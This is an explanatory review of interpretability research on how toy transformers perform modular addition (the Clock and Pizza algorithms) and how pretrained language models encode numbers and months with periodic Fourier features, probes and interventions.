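# Toy-model algorithms in pretrained language models

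## What did small networks learn, and what would count as a match?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, what procedure the network carries out. Its standard test case is modular addition, where sums wrap round at a fixed number, as 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A toy network, which is a small network trained from scratch on this task alone, often learns to represent numbers as points on circles and add them by combining angles. Pretrained language models learn to predict the next token of general text and are not built for arithmetic, but they also encode numbers in patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Researchers dispute whether these models add the same way toy networks do, partly because "the same way" can mean at least four different things.

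### How a transformer works, and how researchers read one

Pretrained language models and most of the toy networks are transformers. A transformer takes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector learned in training. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every position it can draw on and takes a weighted mixture of the information there. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, pass each resulting value through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and multiply by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are the neurons.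 An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score per possible answer. Training lowers the loss, a number that is small when the right answer gets high probability.

Researchers commonly use two tools to describe what a network's activity contains. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that a researcher can plot 128-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions. A linear probe is a linear function fitted to read some property, such as the units digit of a number, from the activations, then tested on examples not used in the fitting. Two other tools change the network's activity. Ablation removes part of the activity or replaces it with an average, and measures how much worse the output becomes. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another, say from 8 + 7 into 8 + 6, and checks whether the answer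 changes from 14 to 15 as predicted.

The discrete Fourier transform finds repeating patterns in a list. Take one coordinate of the embedding and write down its value for each number from 0 to P − 1, giving x₀, x₁, … x₍P₋₁₎. For each whole-number frequency k, compute two sums over all n:

C(k) = Σ xₙ cos(2πkn/P)  and  S(k) = Σ xₙ sin(2πkn/P)

Both sums stay small unless the list rises and falls about k times from start to end. A smooth wave with period T therefore gives a peak, or Fourier spike, at k = P/T. Over the numbers 0 to 99, for example, a wave that repeats every ten numbers gives a peak at k = 10. Embeddings have many coordinates, so researchers transform each one and combine the sizes at each frequency. If one direction in the embedding varies as the cosine at some frequency and another varies as the sine, the pair forms a Fourier feature, and plotting one against the other puts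 the numbers on a circle.

### Addition modulo 113

Researchers found the circles before they found the algorithm. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and applied PCA to its embeddings at several stages. They were studying grokking, an effect that Power and colleagues had reported earlier that year, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later starts to get new ones right. Early in training, the plots had no visible structure. By the time the network answered unseen sums perfectly, the embeddings lay on a circle. Liu and colleagues also explained why an orderly layout helps. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, then a network that has learned the answer to 6 + 8 can also answer 5 + 9 without training on it. They did not trace how a transformer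 computes with this layout.

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum took up that question in an August 2022 post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. In the full paper that followed, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The input is "a b =", and the network predicts the answer at the position of the equals sign. It has 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through that data.

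A Fourier transform of its embedding matrix has sizeable values at only six frequencies, and later layers use five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Writing w for 2πk/113, the computation at each of these frequencies goes as follows. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

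cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then score each candidate c by how closely its angle matches the sum, which gives a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). The logit is largest when c is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, but it is now usually called by a later name, the Clock algorithm.

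On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 can be worked out this way by hand. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their coordinates (cosine first) are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The formulas above give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. That point is at 60°, the position of 2. Adding the angles gives the same answer, since 240° + 180° = 420°, which is 60° past a full turn. No step counts to 14 and subtracts 12, because angles a full turn apart are the same point on the circle.

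On this circle, the right answer, 2, scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. It scores cos 0° = 1, while 1 and 3 each score cos 30° ≈ 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is worth 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap. There, 8 + 6 comes to 300°, which is again the position of 2, but 1 and 3 are each 150° away.

| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Sum |
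|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Using several frequencies matters more with 113 numbers. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only reshuffles the same 113 evenly spaced points, so at any single frequency some wrong answer sits about 3° from the right one and scores 0.998. At k = 14 that is the answer off by 8. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99, which rules it out, but an answer off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies, and a third frequency, k = 52, is needed to lower its total. Added with equal weights, the five waves reach 5 at the right answer, about 1.4 at an answer off by 8 and about 2.6 at one off by 16. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and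 colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits the handful that trained networks use.

The 2023 result was persuasive because several kinds of evidence agreed. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in all the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder was noise. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions among the MLP neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that the output weights read from. Removing activity along those directions made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

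Four more networks of the same design, started from different random weights, learned the same procedure but used different frequencies. Each used three or four, while the main network used five. Since the frequencies vary even among these toy networks, we shouldn't expect a language model to use the same ones.

### The same circles, a different computation

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock algorithm and found an alternative to it. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention weights. The fixed weights meant that the network could only add the two embeddings with equal weight and had no easy way to multiply them. Both versions learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy.

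The fixed-attention network averages the two points, then doubles the angle of the result. In the clock example, the midpoint of 8 (at 240°) and 6 (at 180°) lies at 210°, and doubling gives 420°, or 60°, which is the number 2 again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line, or which pair of opposite "pizza slices", the midpoint falls in. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. However, this method adds an extra factor to the score, which becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)). The extra factor is zero when a and b lie directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, the pairs 8 + 2, 7 + 1 and 9 + 3 all have their midpoint at the exact centre of the clock face, although their answers are 10, 8 and 0. Using more circles compensates for this, and the network's accuracy rose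 from 32.8% of sums with one circle to 91.4% with three.

That factor lets a researcher distinguish Pizza from Clock using the network's outputs, because the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are under Pizza but not under Clock. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and fitted both formulas to its logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance. The incorrect Clock formula still explained about 75%, which could easily have been taken as support for Clock in a study that tested no other formula. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings; others arranged the numbers along lines or more tangled curves.

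Recent work has put the depth of the split between Clock and Pizza in doubt. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, the values entering the first layer of neurons formed the filled disc of averaged points that Pizza predicts. They concluded that the pure Clock, in which the summed angle is already on the rim of the circle at that stage, does not arise in practice. This result concerns the middle of the computation more than its end, since they too found logits lying close to a circle, and a network can compute a score near cos(w(a+b−c)) from the disc. The Clock formula may therefore describe a trained network's output well but be wrong about how the network computes it.

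### Four things "the same algorithm" can mean

The weakest claim that a pretrained language model uses "the same algorithm" is that the same representation can be read out of it. If its number embeddings contain circles (which, on one account, combine with a straight line to form a helix), this means that its activations contain the cosine and sine of a number at some period. PCA plots, Fourier spikes and linear probes are the right evidence for this, provided the probe works on numbers it was not fitted to and the researcher has ruled out other sources of a circular pattern. Failing to find a circle is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Liu and colleagues warned, no method of reducing high-dimensional data to fewer dimensions is sure to find its structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from modular multiplication, in which the ordinary Fourier transform of a trained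 network looks dense and patternless. Writing each number as a power of a fixed base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents, and when the numbers are ordered by exponent, the spectrum has a few clean peaks.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the representation, and the toy networks show why this needs separate proof. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, one of the six frequencies in the embedding played no significant part later in the computation. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in their fixed-attention network. Three of them gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three, just as visible in a plot, gave 16.7%. A probe would have found all six, so evidence of use has to come from intervention. If the model uses the circle, ablating it should hurt arithmetic more than ablating an equally large part of the activity elsewhere, and a patch that turns the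 code for 6 into the code for 7 should raise the answer by one. The patch is the better test because an ablation can do damage for many reasons, whereas one particular wrong answer is hard to explain any other way.

A model could use its circles without adding angles, for example by reading "ends in 6" off a circle of period 10 and looking up what to do next. To support the further claim that the model performs the same operation on the representation, a researcher has to find the intermediate quantity, here the cosine and sine of w(a+b), and show that changing it changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The researcher also needs a prediction on which rival procedures disagree, as Clock and Pizza do for distant pairs. Sun and Toneva (2026) state in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that alignment between a proposed algorithm and a network is necessary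 but does not guarantee that the network runs the algorithm. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without first specifying what it is. Their method makes many variants of each model by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then checks whether the internal representations of one model's variants can be told apart from those of the other's. They tested it on two families of language models, GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023), using a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. Similarity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. They hope the method will allow a small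 model to substitute for a large one. A match between toy and pretrained networks would offer something similar, but their experiments did not include arithmetic.

The most demanding claim is that the weights implement the operation in the same way and that training produced them in the same way. Evidence for the first part comes from following the computation matrix by matrix. In the modulo-113 network, two attention heads do part of the multiplying, because a head's attention weights vary with a and b and multiply the contents it copies. Those heads cover only frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP layer must compute the products at the other three. How an MLP does this was still unexplained in 2023. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained it for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. In those networks, the neurons together approximate an integral.

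To study how a network acquires a mechanism, researchers need saved copies of it from different points in training. Nanda and colleagues used such copies and found that their network first memorised its training examples, then developed the circular mechanism while test accuracy stayed low, and then lost the memorised answers under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With enough training data, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

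Theory has since begun to explain where the frequencies come from. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, traced the preference for Fourier patterns to the statistics of the training examples. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that such training does not always have this result, since a lone neuron need not settle on a single frequency. Language models train on text in which sums are rare and mixed with everything else, so it would be surprising if they learned addition the way small networks do, even if the finished computation were identical.

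The line between operation and implementation depends on how coarsely one describes the procedure. McCracken and colleagues count Clock and Pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm, just as a program can run the same search over a network of links using either of two data structures. In their template, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the overlap of these sets picks out the sum. Zhong and colleagues count two algorithms because they look at the nonlinear step each network needs. The data are compatible with both counts. But a language model that narrows down an answer by several periods at once would match the toy networks on the first description and might not on the second, so anyone reporting a match has to specify which description they mean.

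## How do pretrained language models represent numbers?

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own embedding, so a language model receives 27 as one or more embeddings rather than as a quantity. Llama 3 (2024) has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its input doesn't show that 27 is close to 28 or shares a digit with 37. Any order among those thousand embeddings comes from training. Mistral 7B (2023) has one token per digit, which makes digits easier to represent, but the model still has to combine them.

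### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for repeating patterns by applying the discrete Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to N − 1, with N = 1,000 for Llama 3. At each frequency k, they sum the squared magnitudes over all embedding coordinates and divide by the median over all frequencies. For Llama 3, periods 10, 5 and 2 correspond to k = 100, 200 and 500.

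Every pretrained model they examined has peaks at those three places. The models include transformers (GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3), non-transformer language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText. Zhou and colleagues had reported the same peaks in several transformers in 2024. In modular addition, by contrast, the frequencies changed with the random starting weights.

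Spikes at periods such as 2, 5 and 10 show that part of the embedding depends on the last digit, but they don't show that the digits lie in order around a circle. If the embeddings contained ten unrelated vectors, one for each last digit, that pattern would also repeat every ten numbers, and its spectrum could have peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2.

A peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a probe can read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak, yet a linear probe read last digits from its embeddings no better than chance. The peak measures only how far apart the average embeddings are for the ten groups of numbers that share a last digit, so it can be large even when the embeddings within each group are widely scattered.

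The probe does work in large pretrained models. The table shows its score for residues at five periods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
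| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

A number's remainder modulo 3 depends on all of its digits, so the embeddings of Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 must encode more than the last digit.

### The number 27 as a set of angles

A code made of waves stores a number as one angle per period. At period T, the number n sits at 360° × n/T, ignoring full turns. Here is 27 at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the four that Kantamneni and Tegmark used for the helix they fitted to number representations in 2025:

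| Period | Remainder of 27 | Angle | Cosine and sine | What the angle fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1, 0 | The number is odd |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | It ends in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | It ends in 7 |
| 100 | 27 | 97.2° | −0.13, 0.99 | It ends in 27 |

The last row alone could identify the number, but only if its angle were precise. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, so a little noise would turn 27 into 26 or 28. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart. Once the last digit is known to be 7, the candidates left on the circle of period 100 are 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on, which are also 36° apart. With the two circles combined, each angle can be wrong by almost 18° without changing the answer.

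27 and 127 still have the same code, because all four of their angles match. To separate them, a model needs a longer period or some other measure of size. For period 2, the sine is always zero, so the "circle" is two points on a line, one for even numbers and one for odd.

### Reading out size, digits and exact values

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested whether models represent the size of numbers. They gave LLaMA-2 (2023) and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and at every layer fitted a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half fell within 1% of the right number, a generous margin that for 5,000 allows anything from 4,951 to 5,049. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not help.

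*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) later tested Mistral 7B and found that linear probes explained over 99.8% of the variance in log size on constructed examples that mixed decimal and scientific notation, but 51% on numbers from real scientific papers. The model encodes size imprecisely, and more so in ordinary text.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right answer is 833, for example, a model is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. This suggested that models represent digits separately, since wrong answers should cluster around the right one if models relied on size alone.

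To find it, they fitted a circular probe for each digit, using two directions in activation space chosen so that digit d lands at an angle of 36° × d. They fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy with the same method in other bases was typically below 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence against a size code, because the positions are only 0.18° apart and even a fairly accurate probe would miss the exact number.

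The last digit also shows up in the representations of words that are not numerals. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They found such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP layer, which feeds the head. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions. From the autoencoder they extracted ten directions, one for each remainder modulo 10. The direction for 2 is present in the representations of "32" and "172", and also in those of "second", "twelve" and "February".

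Gould and colleagues checked this with a linear probe trained only on numerals to read their last digit. The probe still gave the right position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. Several of the neurons that mattered most for counting up also fired at every tenth number. None of this shows that the model represents numbers on a circle, because a sparse autoencoder finds separate directions and could return ten of them whether or not they lie in order around a circle.

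The size and digit probes did not settle how exact the embeddings themselves are. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, took the embeddings of 0 to 999 from Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models and tried to recover each number exactly. Each model has only one embedding of 27, so if that embedding is held out for testing, an ordinary classifier has no example of 27 to train on and cannot learn to choose it. Their sinusoidal probe uses a formula to compute a pattern of sines and cosines for each of the thousand candidates. It then compresses an embedding to 100 values and picks the candidate whose pattern fits best. Because the formula also gives a pattern for 27, the probe can choose 27 without having trained on it.

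They split the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe fitted on the rest. Accuracy was nearly perfect for almost every model, and higher than with probes based on size, log size or binary digits. It was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the probe did not create the order itself. The result is evidence against the idea that models learn only imprecise representations of numbers. However, it concerns single-token embeddings, whereas Zhu and colleagues probed later activations for numbers of up to ten digits.

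The choice of probe also affects whether a model's answer can be recovered. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe failed to recover the first digit of a model's answer to a three-digit sum, while a circular probe recovered it as well as a small neural network did.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings have little visible wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than most of the models with regular waves. Accurate addition therefore does not require regular waves in the embeddings. The model could still build them in later layers, which Kadlčík and colleagues did not probe.

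### How alike are the codes?

Many of the same researchers then asked whether different models learn the same code. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. For each pair of models, they measured how well the two agree on which numbers have similar embeddings. Agreement was always higher for numbers than for random pieces of words, though the Phi models matched the others less well. The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in all eight models, while random word pieces showed no such match. The exact count means little, because they chose 63 as the largest set with complete agreement.

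"Universal" is too strong because the study excluded models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, which left out OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

They also tracked the encoding through the layers of six models, using numbers in recipes, dates, medical codes and mathematics problems. A new version of the probe, with one adjustable sine wave per feature, recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time in most cases. Probes fitted on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B worked on most other layers, except the first and last. Much of this consistency comes from the residual stream, which can carry a number's encoding through many layers that do nothing with it.

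Probes fitted on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but those fitted on artificial prompts did not work on natural text. This is a reason for caution about earlier studies, most of which used artificial prompts, including those of Zhu and colleagues and Levy and Geva.

### Line, digits or waves?

These studies describe how models represent numbers as a line, a set of digits or a set of waves, and the descriptions overlap. The circle that Levy and Geva fitted for the units digit is the wave of period 10. For the tens digit, the digit and wave descriptions differ a little. A digit circle puts every number from 20 to 29 at 72°, while a wave of period 100 moves gradually from 72° at 20 to 104.4° at 29. Because the gap is always smaller than one digit's step of 36°, a probe designed for either pattern would partly succeed on the other. Pairs such as 29 and 30 would distinguish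 the two patterns, since the digit circle jumps by 36° from 29 to 30 and the wave moves by only 3.6°.

Wave and linear representations also overlap, because a slow cosine wave falls steadily over less than half its period and so works as a rough measure of size. But no wave of this kind produces the logarithmic spacing that several studies have found, in which 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200.

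Language models seem to represent both a number's size and its digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Differences in log size explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding a second predictor, the number of digits one would have to change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other, raised this to about 73%. Telling the models to treat the inputs as integers or as strings of characters changed how much each factor mattered, but both still had an effect.

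Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that number representations mainly reflect size. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, log size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances between number representations, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. But Cacioli used only 26 numbers, and 16 of the 17 above nine end in 0, so the sample could hardly reveal a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers. Even in a better sample, a pattern that explained little of the variation could matter a great deal, because an answer with the wrong last digit is wrong.

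These are most likely parts of one code, which combines a compressed measure of size with periodic components that determine the digits. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) is a hand-built code of this kind. It combines sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten with a term for log size and another for the sign. The claims that models store numbers only as values or only as digits do conflict, but Levy and Geva themselves allow that several redundant codes may coexist.

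### Readable does not mean used

These probes show what a researcher can read out of a model, but not whether the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues could read the first number of a sum at every later position in the prompt, but replacing the activations between and after the numbers barely changed the answer, except at the last token, where the result appears. Cacioli found a similar mismatch between layers. In early layers, where the size pattern was weakest, changing activations along the size direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as much as random changes did, but the ratio was only 1.2 in later layers, where the pattern was clearest.

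Some interventions do show that the code influences outputs. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral 7B's activations toward larger values in six middle layers and got a larger answer 73% of the time, which shows that the code affects the answer's size but not that it sets a precise value. Gould and colleagues took the representation of "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, and the successor head then favoured "eighth". The same method worked for 89% of the upward changes they tried on the numbers 20 to 29, but it usually failed when the new digit was smaller. For instance, when they subtracted the direction for 5 from 35 and added the one for 3, the head gave a high score to 43 rather than 33, so it must use more than the last digit.

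In Llama 3 1B, a probe by Kadlčík and colleagues gave the wrong value for 0, 4, 977 and 999. They then adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the wave pattern, which cut the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%.

Levy and Geva tested the circles most directly. They reversed the two directions for one digit in Llama 3 8B, which should move the digit half a turn and change 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in only 10–15% of cases, though this is far above the 0.1% they would expect from a random replacement. It came close in about half. However, the test could not show that the model uses the circles to add, because the prompt was the number plus 0, which a model can answer by copying.

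## Why does training on text produce periodic features?

Language models learn number embeddings with features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and they place the months on a circle, even though sums are rare in ordinary text and predicting the next token does not require modular arithmetic. Much of the explanation is which words appear near each other in the text and how often people write each number. The months are the easiest case to derive because they form a cycle. For numbers, which do not, the evidence comes mainly from models that researchers trained on altered text.

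### Why the months fall on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from models much simpler than transformers. Word2vec (2013) and similar methods give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear close together. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j near each other. The normalised co-occurrence of the pair is

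Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ and M is 0. For two words that occur together twice as often as they would by chance, M is (2 − 1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

Earlier work had shown that word2vec-style training approximately learns the main eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of values that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of every word's embedding. We can therefore use the eigenvectors to predict where the words will lie without training a model.

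Karkada and colleagues assume that M depends only on the number of months d between two months, counted the shorter way round the year, so each entry can be written as C(d). January and February then have the same value as November and December, or December and January. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is therefore the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the matrix circulant, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sines and cosines.

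To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and take the list whose entry for month m is cos(30°km), where k is a whole number. Multiplying this list by the matrix gives, for month m, a sum over all offsets d from −5 to 6:

Σ C(|d|) cos(30°k(m+d)) = Σ C(|d|) [cos(30°km) cos(30°kd) − sin(30°km) sin(30°kd)]

The sine terms cancel, because the months d places ahead and d places behind have the same C but opposite sines, and at d = 6 the sine is zero. What remains is the original list times a number that is the same for every month:

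λₖ = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°k) + C(2) cos(60°k) + … + C(5) cos(150°k)] + C(6) cos(180°k)

The list with entries sin(30°km) has the same eigenvalue, λₖ, as the matching cosine list. The cosine and sine coordinates are therefore equal in size, so they put the months on a circle with a radius proportional to √λₖ.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each extra month of separation, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The formula then gives these eigenvalues:

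| k | Angle between neighbouring months | Eigenvalue | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 1.98 | Twelve points in calendar order |
| 2 | 60° | 0.98 | Six points; January and July coincide |
| 3 | 90° | 0.61 | Four points; January, May and September coincide |
| 4 | 120° | 0.42 | Three points; January, April, July and October coincide |
| 5 | 150° | 0.36 | Twelve points, with neighbours far apart |
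| 6 | 180° | 0.33 | Two points on a line |

The slowest wave, k = 1, has the largest circle because C decreases smoothly as the interval grows. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows the months in calendar order. A third component adds part of the circle at k = 2 and bends the loop into a saddle, a shape that researchers had already seen in language models.

### How well real text fits

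Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the assumption on text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. Interval averages explained 87% of the variation among the entries of the month matrix. The four largest eigenvalues formed two rough pairs: 2.17 and 1.59 at k = 1, and 0.88 and 0.76 at k = 2. The two values in each pair would be equal if the symmetry were exact, so it holds only approximately in text.

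The months' measured positions closely matched the predicted geometry. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart on the larger circle and 66° apart on the smaller one, against predictions of 30° and 60°. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names. The word "may" occurs about six times as often as the other months because it is usually a verb, so the researchers used a filter to keep only likely months. Without the filter, the average similarity was 0.90.

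Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B (2024), a transformer from Google. Both had the predicted circle. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes. In Gemma, "May" lies off the circle when the prompt is only the month's name. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer, which cannot happen with fixed word vectors. The proof covers only word-vector models, so the evidence for transformers is this empirical match. The same theory also predicts waves for sequences that never repeat, such as historical years, so a wave alone does not show that a concept is cyclic.

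Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from sentences that mention two months. They set all the month–month entries of the matrix to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left "May" out of the plot, and the other months still formed a circle in the right order.

The circle survives because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In Karkada and colleagues' model, each seasonal word i has a peak time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on the gap between their peak times. This is the same symmetry as before, but it now applies to far more than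 twelve words. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, while the deleted block always has 144 entries, so deleting it barely changes the eigenvectors.

Small reconstructions support this explanation. Using the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words gave a circle, even with the month–month entries set to zero. Using the months and the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not put the months in order.

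*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found the circle in even cruder data, which recorded only whether each of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia text. PCA on the twelve columns for the months gave a circle before any training. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, learned the same circle from these records, with "Christmas" close to December.

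In a synthetic test with twelve cyclic features, an autoencoder with a ReLU output arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own direction instead. Limited dimensions therefore matter for this type of network, but they matter less for word vectors, whose inner products have to reproduce M regardless of how many dimensions the vectors have.

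None of these systems had to add months. A circle of months in a language model is therefore not by itself evidence that the model does calendar arithmetic, though the model could use the circle for that.

### Why number features repeat every ten

Unlike months, numbers have no natural cycle. Their periods come from the decimal system and from people's preference for round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in a 100-million-word collection of British English. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. Multiples of ten were more common than other numbers of similar size. Which numbers count as round depends on the base. For minutes, 15 and 30 are round because an hour has 60 minutes.

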